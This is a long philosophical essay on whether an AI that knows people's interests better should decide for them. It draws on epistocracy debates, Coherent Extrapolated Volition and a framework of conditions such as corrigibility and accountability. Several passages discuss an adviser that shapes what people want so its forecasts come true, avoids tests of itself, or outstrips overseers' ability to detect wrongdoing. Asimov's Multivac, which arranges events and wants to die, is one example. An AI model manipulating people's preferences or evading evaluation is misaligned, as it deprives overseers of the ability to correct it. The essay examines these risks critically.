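An adviser could understand someone's values perfectly only if those values were definite, and "interests" has at least four meanings. It can mean what a person says she wants, what she would want if she knew the facts, what she would want after long reflection, or what is good for her regardless of what she wants. An adviser may know much more than she does about one of these and no more than a neighbour would about another.

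Suppose a town with 8,000 voters has only one factory, a lead smelter, and the council has called a vote on whether to close it. Ruth drives a crane there, as her father did, and her two children go to the school downwind. She plans to vote to keep the smelter open.

### Four meanings of "interests"

Ruth *says she wants* the factory. An adviser can learn this by asking her, and she can check its answer immediately because she knows what she said. An adviser that had read her messages might predict her vote before she had decided, and she could check the prediction on polling day.

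She might want something different *if informed*, because she believes that the dust is harmless and that the smelter will run for another thirty years. Suppose blood tests show high levels of lead in a quarter of the pupils, and the owners are planning to leave in six years anyway. An adviser would have to know these facts and also how Ruth would respond to them, which depends on how she weighs her job against her children's health. The adviser can check by telling her and seeing whether she changes her mind. This works if she can follow the evidence and has some reason to believe it besides the adviser's word.

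*Ideal reflection* would give Ruth unlimited time to think, people who disagree with her to talk to, and the chance to correct traits she isn't proud of. She might discover that she is attached to the factory mainly out of loyalty to her father, even though he never liked the place. Or she might decide that loyalty is the best thing about her. To know which conclusion she would reach, an adviser would need to predict how years of thought would change her. It would also need to know which changes were improvements, since long reflection can make people bitter too. Ruth could check the first few steps by doing that thinking herself, but she would have to trust the adviser about the rest.

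Finally, some things may be *good for her whatever she wants*. Health is the usual example, and friendship and worthwhile work are others, though philosophers disagree about whether any such goods exist. To advise her about them, the adviser would need a correct theory of what makes a life go well, which no amount of data about Ruth could provide. She could ask a doctor to check what it told her about lead, but if it said that a few more healthy years were worth more than a working life she was proud of, she could only argue, and a much cleverer adviser would probably win even if it was wrong.

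### Estimating how an informed public would vote

Jason Brennan argues in the Los Angeles Times (2016) that voters, like the river town's residents, have little reason to inform themselves, because one vote almost never changes the result. He proposes a "simulated oracle", in which everyone votes, says which policies they support, takes a short test of political knowledge, and gives their demographic details. A statistician then estimates what the same population would have supported if it had been better informed, and the government could follow that estimate instead of the vote count.

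Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, sets out a method that builds on work by the political scientist Scott Althaus. It starts with a survey and fits a model of the probability that a person supports a policy:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bK + cX))

K is the person's score on the knowledge test, and X stands for circumstances such as age, income, religion and party. The statistician estimates a, b and c from the survey answers, then raises everyone's K to the maximum, leaves X unchanged, and averages the new probabilities.

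A simpler version for the smelter town needs only two kinds of household and two levels of knowledge.

| Voters | Number | Share who vote to close |
|---|---|---|
| Factory households, low score | 2,000 | 20% |
| Factory households, high score | 1,000 | 30% |
| Other households, low score | 4,000 | 50% |
| Other households, high score | 1,000 | 70% |

In the actual vote, 3,400 people, or 42.5 per cent, want to close the smelter, so it stays open. The estimate assumes that every low scorer would vote like the high scorers in the same kind of household. That gives 30 per cent of the 3,000 people in factory households and 70 per cent of the other 5,000, which is 4,400 votes or 55 per cent, so the smelter closes. If only the high scorers voted, the result would be a tie, because factory households make up half of the high scorers but only three eighths of the town. Brennan therefore thinks that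 the estimate avoids the common complaint that epistocracy gives more power to groups that are already better off.

Ahlstrom-Vij tried the method on a 2017 British survey, taken a year after the referendum on leaving the European Union. Support for remaining among respondents rose from 49.4 per cent to 54.5 per cent. It rose to 55.7 per cent when he left party and union membership out of the model, and only to 51.9 per cent when he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes. Remaining wins in all three models, but in a closer vote the winner might depend on the model. Choosing a model means deciding which of a person's traits to hold fixed and which might have been different if she had known more. He suggests averaging the reasonable models, which would still require someone to decide which models are reasonable.

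In other studies he describes, better-informed voters would not have changed the winner in any of six American presidential elections, but would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

The estimate treats the difference between high and low scorers as the effect of knowledge. But suppose the high scorers in other households mostly own their homes, which will be worth more once the smelter has gone. Then some of the 70 per cent reflects house prices. Ingham and Wiens argue that selecting voters for competence will often favour people with other traits that make them more likely to vote wrongly. They are criticising systems that exclude people. The simulated oracle excludes nobody, but it bases its picture of an informed voter on the high scorers, so a similar worry applies. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if critics can name such a trait,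 the statistician can add it to the model, and that if possible unknown bias were enough to reject a system, we would have to reject every electoral system. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but an ordinary count doesn't depend on a theory of why Ruth votes as she does.

The test is another weak point. Brennan suggests questions such as which party controls Congress, and would use the American citizenship exam or let voters choose the test. Knowing who controls Congress is weak evidence that a voter knows much about lead. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that people who know a lot about one part of politics tend to know a lot about the others. Somin (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy*, thinks our biggest problem may be that we don't know enough to make any such system work well.

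Ahlstrom-Vij's argument for following the estimate even if most voters chose the opposite is that the preferences you would have if informed are your real ones. He imagines someone who supports cutting immigration because she believes it will help the economy, then learns that the cuts harm it. He argues that she will regret her own support more than a stranger's because she acted against what she really wanted. But she may regret it more simply because it was hers. His account is still plausible for mistakes about means. If Ruth votes to keep the smelter only because she thinks the dust is safe for her children, there is a good sense in which she doesn't want what she voted for.

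She can't check the estimate, however. It puts the chance that she would want to close the smelter if she were informed at 30 per cent, and she could only find out by becoming informed. The town could instead tell everyone about the blood tests and hold the vote again. Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that a few days of briefing can replace years of following politics, which is a fair objection for national elections but a weaker one for a vote on a single smelter.

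### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Brennan considers what people would want if they were informed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) goes further and considers what they would want after reflection. He was at the Singularity Institute, which worked on making future AI safe, and wanted to know what goal to give an AI far more capable than people. He thought that any list of moral principles the programmers wrote would leave out something people care about, and that programmers deserve no more say than anyone else. He therefore proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want.

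Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*. For larger questions, the AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree.

The AI would also track how far to trust its estimates. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, *muddle* is how far they contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. If Ruth would change her mind as soon as she saw the blood tests, the distance is short. It is medium if she would need years of education and argument, and long if she could make no sense of the conclusion. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear wish held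 by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, and that the AI should need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one. He then had second thoughts about building in these rules from the start, in case they made the system too hard to improve. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely.

He meant the procedure as a starting point. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might replace it with a constitution, another kind of AI or nothing, and he hoped that people would eventually grow wise enough to vote directly.

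One difficulty is that the extrapolated person may be somebody else. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. If education can change someone's wants that much, it is not obvious why the scientist's wants should govern the hunter-gatherer. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that it should be easier for a distant extrapolated self to forbid something than to command it. A wiser Ruth whom the present Ruth couldn't understand might be able to stop her from doing something terrible, but not order her to take up a new way of life.

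Another worry is that the extrapolated majority might be unkind. Yudkowsky accepted that 80 per cent of humanity might agree to disenfranchise the other 20. He still refused to build in a list of rights, because he expected to get some of them wrong and didn't think he was entitled to impose them. He relied instead on a possible "Last Judge", a person who would see the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or reject it. But he observed that people from 1800 would be horrified by much of life in 2000, including some of its moral progress, so a judge's horror would not be a reliable reason to reject the outcome.

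Ordinary people could check very little. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would harm them by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, since they ought to work out their own philosophy. This is close to Susan Calvin's guess about why Asimov's Machines kept silent. But he wanted any rules the AI set for the world to be few enough for people to learn and understand, and he denied that it would have any moral authority, so someone who disagreed with it would have no duty to change her mind.

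Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't extrapolate one another like this, because they are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision. Yudkowsky exempted the AI, arguing that different precautions apply to it and that nobody should trust it until they have seen it work.

### The argument from better knowledge

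"It knows my interests better, so its choice serves me better" sounds like one step, but it needs several premises. For the smelter town, they are:

1. There is a fact about what is in Ruth's interest.
2. The adviser knows this fact better than she does.
3. It will choose according to what it knows.
4. The choice is as good for her if the adviser makes it as if she does.
5. What serves Ruth and what serves her neighbours can be combined into one choice that serves them all.
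6. So the adviser's choice serves the townspeople better than their own.

The argument works only if "interest" means the same thing throughout, but the evidence for the second premise often concerns a different sense of the word from the one in the conclusion. An adviser that has correctly predicted Ruth's purchases and votes for ten years has shown that it knows what she will choose. It could correctly predict that she will vote for the smelter because she is wrong about the dust, and her vote would still be a mistake. Its record is not evidence that it knows what she would want after reflection, or what is good for her.

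The opposite premise, that people know best what is good for them, can't be taken for granted either. Ruth knows better than any adviser what driving the crane is like, but a chemist can tell her more about what is in the dust. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider the premise as a reason for letting the people affected by AI systems decide what rules the systems follow. They think it needs more defence because people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. But they also say that experts' biases may disadvantage some groups.

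The third premise fails if the adviser has purposes of its own, as the TechnoCore does in Simmons's novels. But the argument has problems even if the adviser is loyal.

### Wants that people form by choosing

Before the campaign, most people in the town had never asked themselves whether they would rather live in a place that makes things or one that is safe for children. After three months of meetings, Ruth has an opinion, which she formed by arguing with her neighbours and imagining how she would explain her vote to her children. In January, an adviser could not have identified her interest, because it didn't exist yet.

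Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make a similar point about whole peoples in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They argue that how people are asked shapes what they prefer, and that no collective will exists apart from a procedure for expressing it. They would let AI summarise people's opinions to help them find common ground, but not make binding decisions. Even Yudkowsky expected that people would probably have to settle some moral questions by deciding them.

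The best reply is that a good enough adviser could predict the opinion Ruth will form and save her the meetings. This reply is strong if she would reach the same view however the campaign went, though she would miss the reasons the meetings would have given her. But suppose the adviser predicts that most people will come to be glad of whichever choice the town makes, whether it closes the smelter or keeps it. That prediction may be right, but it doesn't favour either choice. Yudkowsky's AI would leave such options open and wait for people to decide.

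The objection covers only part of the vote, however. Lead harms children whatever the town decides to value.

### Knowing everyone doesn't settle who should lose

An adviser could know everything about the town's 8,000 voters, including exactly how much each would gain or lose from a decision, and still not know which rule to use to weigh those gains and losses. Suppose each of the 3,000 voters in factory households would lose 10 units of well-being if the smelter closed, and each of the other 5,000 would gain 5. A rule that maximises total well-being would keep the smelter open, because the losses add up to 30,000 and the gains to 25,000. A rule that follows the majority's interests would close it. So would a rule that puts the worst-off first, if they are the people who live beside the chimney and can't afford to move.

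A defender could say that a clever adviser will find a better plan, such as filters on the chimney or a gradual closure with pay for the workers. This is a real advantage, since many conflicts are bad only because nobody has thought of a third option. But somebody has to pay for the filters, so the plan may reduce the conflict without ending it.

The defender could also say that the adviser can work out which rule people would accept if they were better informed, but better-informed people may not agree on one. Ahlstrom-Vij expects informed voters to divide more sharply along party lines, because they are better at seeing which policies fit their values, and he doesn't want his model to remove these disagreements. Yudkowsky's idea of giving more weight to strong and consistent wishes is itself a rule about whose wishes give way. Steingrüber and Baum point out that reasonable people disagree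 about which considerations matter and how much, so no expert can simply show that one answer is correct. This objection does not apply to a decision that concerns Ruth alone, but very few votes concern only one person.

### When the adviser shapes what people want

In "All the Troubles of the World", Asimov's computer Multivac has nearly all the information an adviser could want. From the age of eighteen, everyone reports their secret thoughts and deeds to it and updates the record every year. Multivac uses these records to predict crimes, and officials step in before the crimes happen. Anyone can also ask it for help with a personal problem at a booth, and people trust its answers completely.

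One day Multivac reports a 12.3 per cent chance that Joseph Manners of Baltimore will commit a crime worse than murder, the destruction of Multivac. Officials put him under house arrest, then take him away, and the probability climbs to 22.4 per cent. Manners truthfully protests that he is planning nothing. The officials have forgotten that children have no file of their own and appear only in their fathers'. The prediction is really about his sixteen-year-old son Ben, who goes to a booth to ask how he can help his father. Multivac sends him to Washington with detailed instructions that end with pulling a small lever, and the guards catch him just in time. Ali Othman, the official who works out what happened, realises that Multivac chose the family because Ben looked like a page and could walk past the guards. It had set off the events it was predicting. Othman asks Multivac what it wants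 most, and it answers, "I want to die."

Ben wants to help his father all along, and Multivac makes its forecast more likely by arranging his circumstances, not by changing his wishes. But Asimov also writes that once people were convinced that nobody could outsmart Multivac, "even the intention of crime fell off", so its forecasts had helped to change what people wanted. Most people would welcome that change, but an adviser with this kind of influence could also produce changes that nobody would have chosen.

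An adviser could do the same to the smelter town without meaning any harm. Suppose it recommends closing the smelter and predicts that 70 per cent of residents will be glad in ten years. Over those years it answers their questions about the closure, suggests new careers, and helps the teachers plan lessons on the town's history, and the prediction comes true. If the town had kept the smelter, ten years of similar help might have made 70 per cent glad of that instead. The forecast's accuracy is therefore no evidence that closing was the better choice.

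The town could test for this by comparing itself with similar towns that the adviser doesn't reach, or by having the adviser seal some forecasts and then stay out of the matters they cover. Both tests become harder as more of life depends on the adviser. An adviser judged by how satisfied people are would also have a reason to avoid such tests, because changing what people want may be easier than giving them what they want.

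The best reply is that influence alone can't be the problem, since parents, schools and friends shape all our wants and we are usually grateful. An adviser might even help people want better things, as a good teacher does. This is right, but parents and teachers disagree with one another, and children can compare what they hear, whereas one adviser may push a whole town in the same direction. Yudkowsky's own proposal raised a related problem, because his AI would act on what people were going to value while being one of the main influences on those values. He wrote that he was still working out how to avoid this circularity.

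It would help to ask people before an influence begins whether they accept it, because the influence itself may cause them to approve of it afterwards. The council could publish what the adviser plans to tell the town's children about the smelter, so that Ruth could object while she still disagreed.

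## Epistocracy: does knowing better give a right to rule?

If the council publishes the adviser's plans and Ruth objects, somebody still has to decide how much her objection counts against a system that knows far more than she does. One answer is that it counts for nothing and the town should let the system govern. At its strongest, the argument has three premises:

1. Some decisions about common matters are better than others.
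2. The AI finds the better ones far more reliably than the voters do.
3. People have a right to good decisions, because they must live under them whether they agree or not.

On this argument, the AI should decide. Its defenders can accept that Ruth's interests count as much as the mayor's and claim only that she and her neighbours serve those interests badly.

It is hard to deny that some decisions are better than others. Viehoff points out in *Authority and Expertise* that much of what we do, such as criticising politicians or choosing between candidates, makes little sense without political expertise of some kind. Estlund assumes very little in *Democratic Authority* (2007), saying only that if discrimination against women is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, and some people see this better than others. Steingrüber and Baum are more cautious because they think we are unsure whether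 moral questions have a single right answer, and whether we have a reliable way to find it. So it is safe to say that some people know better whether lead harms children, but less safe to say that some know better how many jobs a child's health is worth.

### Dahl's guardians and human weakness

Robert Dahl attacks the second premise in *On Democracy* (1998). He calls guardianship the major rival to democratic ideas and notes that its defenders often compare governing with medicine or flying a plane. He replies that taking a doctor's advice doesn't mean letting her decide whether you have the operation, and that a state, unlike a doctor, enforces its decisions with prison and sometimes death. He quotes the old saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top". Guardians would need both superior knowledge and a lasting resistance to the temptations of power, and he doubts that any group has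 either.

Some of Dahl's objections apply only to human beings. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile, he asked whether experts should control nuclear weapons. He argued that people become experts by specialising, which leaves them ignorant of most other things. He proposed testing anyone who claimed a general science of government by having them state their policies in a dozen areas and asking experts in each area to examine the answers. He was sure that everybody would fail. He gave the example of the American decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same and arms control became harder, as critics relying on common sense had predicted. A well-made AI might pass the test, and might have foreseen the Soviet response.

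Dahl's objection about corruption is also weaker against AI rule. He quotes Benjamin Franklin on ambition and avarice, the love of power and the love of money. An AI has no relatives to favor and need not want wealth. But this has to be true of the particular AI in charge. If its goals are slightly wrong, it will pursue the wrong things even if it is completely honest, and power will give it more opportunities to do so.

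Other objections have little to do with human weakness. Dahl asks who would install the first guardians, who would choose their successors, and how anyone would dismiss bad ones. For an AI, the equivalent questions are who sets its goals, who approves the next version, and who can replace it. Giving the AI better character or more intelligence doesn't answer any of them.

He also argues that choosing between goals is not a technical matter. In the lecture he borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a new strain of flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would certainly save 200. The other has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. On average, each saves 200. People tend to choose the first when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the second when the same outcomes are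 described as deaths, and experts do no better. An AI would at least be consistent and might know the odds exactly, but somebody would still have to decide whether the country should gamble.

Dahl compares ideal guardianship with ideal democracy. Even if both work perfectly, democracy gives everybody the freedom to take part in making the laws they live under, while guardianship gives it only to the guardians. This objection applies in full to a perfect AI. Dahl also distinguishes guardianship from delegation. People who delegate authority can take it back, but under guardianship they have given it up and can regain it only by revolution.

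In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko rejects three of Dahl's arguments: that the people know moral truth as well as any elite, that an elite won't act on moral truth unless the people control it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. He concludes that governing takes abilities that some people inevitably have more of than others. Even if he is right, a defender of AI rule must still answer the argument about freedom, which is not one of these three.

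### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund takes a different route from Dahl, granting that some people know better but denying that this entitles them to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the *expert/boss fallacy* and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may operate on you because you agreed to it, and her skill is your reason for agreeing. Most people never agreed to be governed, so a government needs some other basis for its authority.

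He distinguishes a government's authority from its legitimacy. *Authority* is the moral power to create duties by giving commands, so that, for example, citizens ought to pay a tax because the state requires it. *Legitimacy* is the moral permission to issue and enforce those commands. In his view, a government has either only if it can be justified in a way acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. Unqualified views include those of people who are crazy or vicious, or who believe that their race should rule the others, and objections based on such views don't count. Estlund adapted this principle from the American philosopher John Rawls, and explains that he chose "qualified" because it is a blander word than Rawls's "reasonable" (Estlund 2009).

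A view can be qualified even if it is false. Estlund thinks that even if the pope had a direct line to God's will, it would be wrong to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because they may reasonably doubt it. Suppose one of Ruth's neighbours belongs to a church that teaches that no machine can understand right and wrong. The neighbour may be mistaken, but she isn't crazy or vicious. If Estlund is right, the AI's moral wisdom can't justify its rule over her, even if that wisdom is real.

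Landa and Pevnick (2019) list this as one of two standard objections to epistocracy. The other is that even if everybody agreed on who was cleverest, the clever might be unintentionally biased. AI rule seems to do better here than rule by graduates, since it gives no citizen more power than another. Ruth might mind less if neither she nor the mayor had a vote than if she had one vote and a lawyer had three. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that if an AI forces its values on people, the main coercer is whoever chose those values, and the AI is the means. In that case some citizens do rule the others, without being on the ballot.

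Democracy has to pass Estlund's test too. He argues that if it were valuable only because it is fair, a coin toss would do as well, since nobody would have more influence over the result than anybody else. He thinks we reject the coin toss because we expect people's views to make the outcome somewhat better than chance. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A proper trial has authority even when its verdict is wrong, partly because trials tend to get the verdict right, so a jailer should not free a prisoner he privately thinks innocent. In the same way, a law can bind people even if it taxes them somewhat unjustly. Democracy has to be the most accurate method that all qualified people could accept, but not the most accurate method overall.

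The review *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection doesn't block every form of epistocracy. It then offers a more modest argument against rule by experts, that the available options may depend on who decides. Suppose the river town could build a large basin worth 90 points, a smaller one worth 75, or walls worth 60. The farmers will sell land to a council they can argue with, but will fight a machine in court for years, so the AI, choosing perfectly, gets only the walls. The council chooses badly and picks the smaller basin, but still ends up 15 points ahead. This may go the other way if the farmers trust a machine more than they trust the shopkeepers on the council.

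Another criticism concerns Estlund's substitute for consent. He suggests that a refusal to consent can be void, just as consent given at gunpoint is. Suppose a nurse organising the rescue after a ferry accident tells an unhurt passenger to carry blankets. If it would be wrong of him to refuse her authority, perhaps he has a duty to obey as if he had accepted it. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that this approach would bind people to whichever procedure best solves the problem, which need not be democracy. In a utopia with a very wise AI, the best procedure probably would not be democracy. The same article concedes that citizens with qualified views might reject such a procedure, which raises the problem of the doubting neighbour again.

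### Bad rule wrongs people too

In a reply to Estlund that the economist Bryan Caplan describes in a blog post, *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Jason Brennan agrees that expertise is not enough to justify power over others. He argues instead that ignorance or irrationality is enough to disqualify someone from holding it, and that rule by the well informed is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. He also compares voters to jurors. A defendant convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence has a serious complaint, even if everyone in town had an equal chance of serving. Voters impose their decisions on others as well, so they too owe those people competence.

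This is a strong defence of the third premise, but it doesn't justify AI rule, because disqualifying bad jurors doesn't appoint anyone in their place. Competence is also usually a minimum standard. If a jury listens carefully and makes an honest mistake, the defendant can't complain that a cleverer jury was available. By that standard, voters who take reasonable care keep their right to decide even when an AI would decide better.

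A defender of AI rule can reply that the minimum standard of competence rises as better methods become available. A surgeon who didn't wash his hands in 1800 was following normal practice, but today he would lose his licence. Likewise, once a town has an adviser that nearly always recognises a dangerous flood plan, a council that doesn't consult it may be negligent. This seems to me a good reason to require the council to consult the adviser, but not to let the adviser decide. Surgeons are now expected to wash their hands and read scans, but hospitals still don't let the scanner decide who has surgery.

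### Raz and the record

The philosopher Joseph Raz's *service conception* derives authority from expertise without committing Estlund's fallacy. It holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. A farmer above the river town has a reason not to drain his fields when that would flood the streets below, but he can't tell from his farm when it would. If he would flood people less often by following the river authority's timetable than by relying on his own judgement, he ought to follow it. He needs grounds for thinking that the timetable works, but he doesn't need to understand the authority's model.

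Raz intended this authority to vary by person and by subject. A pharmacologist may have no reason to accept the government's view on the safety of a drug, because she knows more about it. He also excluded matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, as most people think it is when they choose a husband or wife. An AI that knew more than everyone about everything would remove the pharmacologist's exception, so the second exclusion would be almost the only limit on its authority.

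*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers Raz's account the most promising route to legitimate AI rule, but doubts that citizens could check the record it depends on. They would have to compare what happened under the AI with what would have happened otherwise. People can roughly do this for a central bank, because inflation figures are public and legislators have their own economists. A far more capable AI would change so much of the economy that nobody could estimate how things would have gone without it. It could also foresee and shape the measures people used to judge it.

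This can happen without bad intentions. Suppose the smelter town judges its AI by hospital admissions, which fall by 30 per cent in five years. People may be healthier, or the AI may have found that many patients recover just as well at home. Or some may be recovering less well at home, where nobody counts them. To find out, the town needs a better measure, and the AI may be the only one able to tell which measure is better. Rost describes this as a regress, because judging the ruler takes good measures, and judging the measures takes abilities that only the ruler has.

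The regress doesn't apply to everything, because people can see for themselves whether their houses flooded, their children are hungry or there is a war. The people in Asimov's story had good reason to think that the Machines had ended famine, but none to think that closing Vrasayana's plant had helped humanity. On Raz's account, a ruler therefore has more authority over floods than over the gradual remaking of a society, whose effects nobody can separate from everything else that changed.

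### Rost's six conditions

Rost combines these difficulties in one framework. He assumes an AI with a limited role, such as checking that countries keep their treaties. National and local governments keep all their other powers, people can override or dissolve the AI's role, and the role lapses unless they renew it. He also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six conditions, treating each as necessary.

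| Condition | What it asks | Result under a very large capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens accept the justification for its power? | Fails, and existing theory offers no repair |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand reasons and penalise it? | Fails for now, though better tools might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, and perhaps solvable |
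| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and existing theory offers no repair |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, though better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it breaks down? | Fails, though better institutions might help |

Legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience fail *structurally*, that is, however engineers build the system. Non-domination fails on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. Subsidiarity fails because an AI's role grows as it succeeds. Legislatures give it more to do when it does well, it takes on extra tasks in emergencies, and the boundaries between subjects are vague.

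Human institutions show how much these conditions depend on people who can judge for themselves. Ancient Rome could appoint a dictator in an emergency for no more than six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost argues that such limits held because the dictator lived among people who could see what he was doing and punish him for breaking them. Even among humans, a check may be weaker than it looks. In 2012, twelve national parliaments used a formal procedure to object to a proposed European Union regulation, and the European Commission withdrew it. The Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments, not because it accepted the parliaments' objections.

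In human institutions, one check can also make up for the failure of another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one next time. When an AI is much more capable than its overseers, questioning it, contesting its decisions and penalising it all depend on the overseers' ability to tell whether it has done something wrong. If they lose that ability, the checks fail together. Like advisers who share the same errors, three separate bodies that all rely on the AI's own account of what it did may then find nothing wrong with the same bad decision for the town.

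One objection is that Rost's conclusion is built into his method. He takes his conditions from democratic theory, which expects citizens to follow and contest their rulers' reasons, then applies them to a ruler whose reasons citizens can't follow. He replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, but this shows that it can tell human institutions apart, not that it is fair to an AI. His better reply is that the AI's failures to meet the conditions reveal an assumption the theories had never needed to state, that rulers and ruled can understand roughly the same things. A defender of AI rule can accept this and argue that the theories should change. The defender could also ask why an AI must meet all six conditions when existing institutions don't fully meet them either.

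### Hidden reasons and reasons nobody could follow

A ruler's reasoning may be *opaque*, meaning that people can't see it, or *incomprehensible*, meaning that they couldn't follow it even if they saw all of it. Rost's example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. It is a simple statistical model whose maker hides its workings, claiming them as a trade secret, so disclosure would solve the problem. Better tools may also reveal an advanced AI's hidden reasoning, but if that reasoning were incomprehensible, people still couldn't follow it.

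Rost thinks incomprehensibility is the only structural obstacle to legitimacy. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens could reasonably accept the basis on which it is used, so governments must justify themselves with reasons citizens can follow. A judge's 200-page opinion meets this standard because a patient reader could follow it. An AI would fail the standard if its advantage came from thinking in ways no human can, and limiting the AI to reasoning people can follow would remove that advantage.

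But people can justify an answer without following how it was found. If an AI produces a timetable for 200 buses in which no two need the same bay at once, a clerk can check it in an afternoon by going through the bays, even if nobody could follow the search that produced it. A council could adopt this timetable without giving up any of Rawls's requirement, since the reason for adopting it is simple and public. Long arguments need not be a problem either, if many people can check separate parts. The serious cases are decisions with no such check. If an AI recommends flooding a valley now to prevent a war in sixty years, and the only support is a calculation that no human can follow, citizens can assess only the AI's record, which leads back to the difficulties with Raz.

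### Blind deference, and who sets the AI's values

Deference is *blind* when people adopt an adviser's conclusion without any grounds for thinking it reliable on that kind of question. The farmer who follows the river timetable because it has worked for years is deferring, but not blindly. Blind deference could easily arise with COMPAS. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the program's scores in sentencing if they also received warnings about its limits. Rost reports that researchers later found it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who knew very little about each offender. A judge who followed the score without question would have been deferring to an adviser with no special knowledge.

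Revel and Pénigaud fear something similar for a whole people, a collective overreliance in which citizens mistake an AI system's output for their own judgement. Some of the systems they study look for common ground in citizens' opinions and favour statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. Suppose a town has two camps of equal size. Everybody in one camp and a fifth of the other support keeping the smelter, which makes 60 per cent overall. A plan for filters on the chimney has the support of 55 per cent of each camp. A system that looks for agreement across camps will pick the filters, while an ordinary vote between the two might not. Either rule is defensible, but a council that treats the filters as what the town wants has adopted a rule that nobody chose.

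These tools, like any AI ruler, depend on values that somebody gave them. Steingrüber and Baum ask whether experts or the public should choose those values. They argue that because nobody can show which values are correct, the justification for any choice has a gap, which democrats hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say. The need for justification is greatest where an AI can coerce people. A user whose shopping assistant refuses to buy meat can go to the butcher, but if everybody has to shop through that assistant, its makers have effectively banned meat.

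Experts have a reply, since there are rules for choosing when one is unsure which moral theory is right. One is to multiply each theory's verdict on an option by one's confidence in that theory, then add up the results:

value of an option = Σ p(theory) × (how good the theory says the option is)

Suppose the experts in the smelter town have 60 per cent confidence in maximising total well-being, by which keeping the smelter is better by 5 points, and 40 per cent in putting the worst-off first, by which closing it is better by 10. Weighted by confidence, keeping it scores 3 and closing it scores 4, so they close it, even though they have more confidence in the theory that favours keeping it. They would keep it if their confidence in total well-being were above two thirds. The method gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the experts' confidence and on a common scale for comparing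 quite different theories, and the neighbour who distrusts the machine has no reason to accept either.

Democratic methods have gaps too. Any vote or discussion needs rules, such as who takes part and how to count, and some people may reasonably reject these rules before it begins. Any agreement that everyone can accept may also leave so much open that someone has to fill in the details according to their own values. Steingrüber and Baum expect that neither experts nor the public will be enough alone, and favour combining them while preventing any one AI from becoming unavoidable.

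### If the AI is nearly always right

If the doubts about the AI's ability are mistaken and it nearly always finds the best decision, most of Dahl's case against human guardians no longer applies. He rejected guardianship because nobody was so definitely better qualified that others should give them final authority, and he left room for advocates who could solve the problems he raised. Estlund accepts that some people might be more accurate than any democratic procedure, so his objection is meant to hold even here, but it depends on citizens reasonably doubting the expert. If the AI's flood forecasts have been accurate for fifty years, rejecting them is much like rejecting the tide tables, and it is hard to see why one person's doubt should prevent the town from relying on them. The case for letting the AI decide is strong for questions like these, where anyone can check the answers, and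 democracies already hand some comparable decisions to central banks.

Nobody can check the AI's answers about how many lost jobs a child's health is worth, as they can check its forecasts against the river. The AI might be right every time, but the citizens wouldn't know that the second premise was true. They would be accepting a ruler on faith, and Estlund's neighbour would be entitled to a ruler she accepted on faith too. The defender's best answer is that fifty years of good forecasts are some evidence of good judgement on other questions. That is true, but a brilliant forecaster may still care too little about crane drivers.

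If Dahl is right about the freedom to make one's own laws, people would lose something valuable by letting an AI rule, even if they knew it was right. They could keep that freedom while following the AI's advice nearly all the time, as long as they could take back any power they gave it. A defender of AI rule would answer that voters will sometimes choose wrongly and people will die as a result. Dahl's argument doesn't answer this objection, because he compares an ideal democracy with ideal guardians, and when both govern equally well, people can choose democracy for its freedom without being governed worse. If the AI governs better than voters ever could, a democrat has to say how many avoidable deaths that freedom is worth.

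## Paternalism and the kind master

Some of those avoidable deaths would be of people who had chosen the risk themselves. Suppose Arthur is seventy-eight and climbs a ladder every October to pick his own apples. He knows that men his age sometimes fall off ladders and die, and his fall would hurt nobody else. The town's AI correctly calculates that he would probably live longer if he stopped. If the AI stops him for that reason, it is acting paternalistically, however kind it is.

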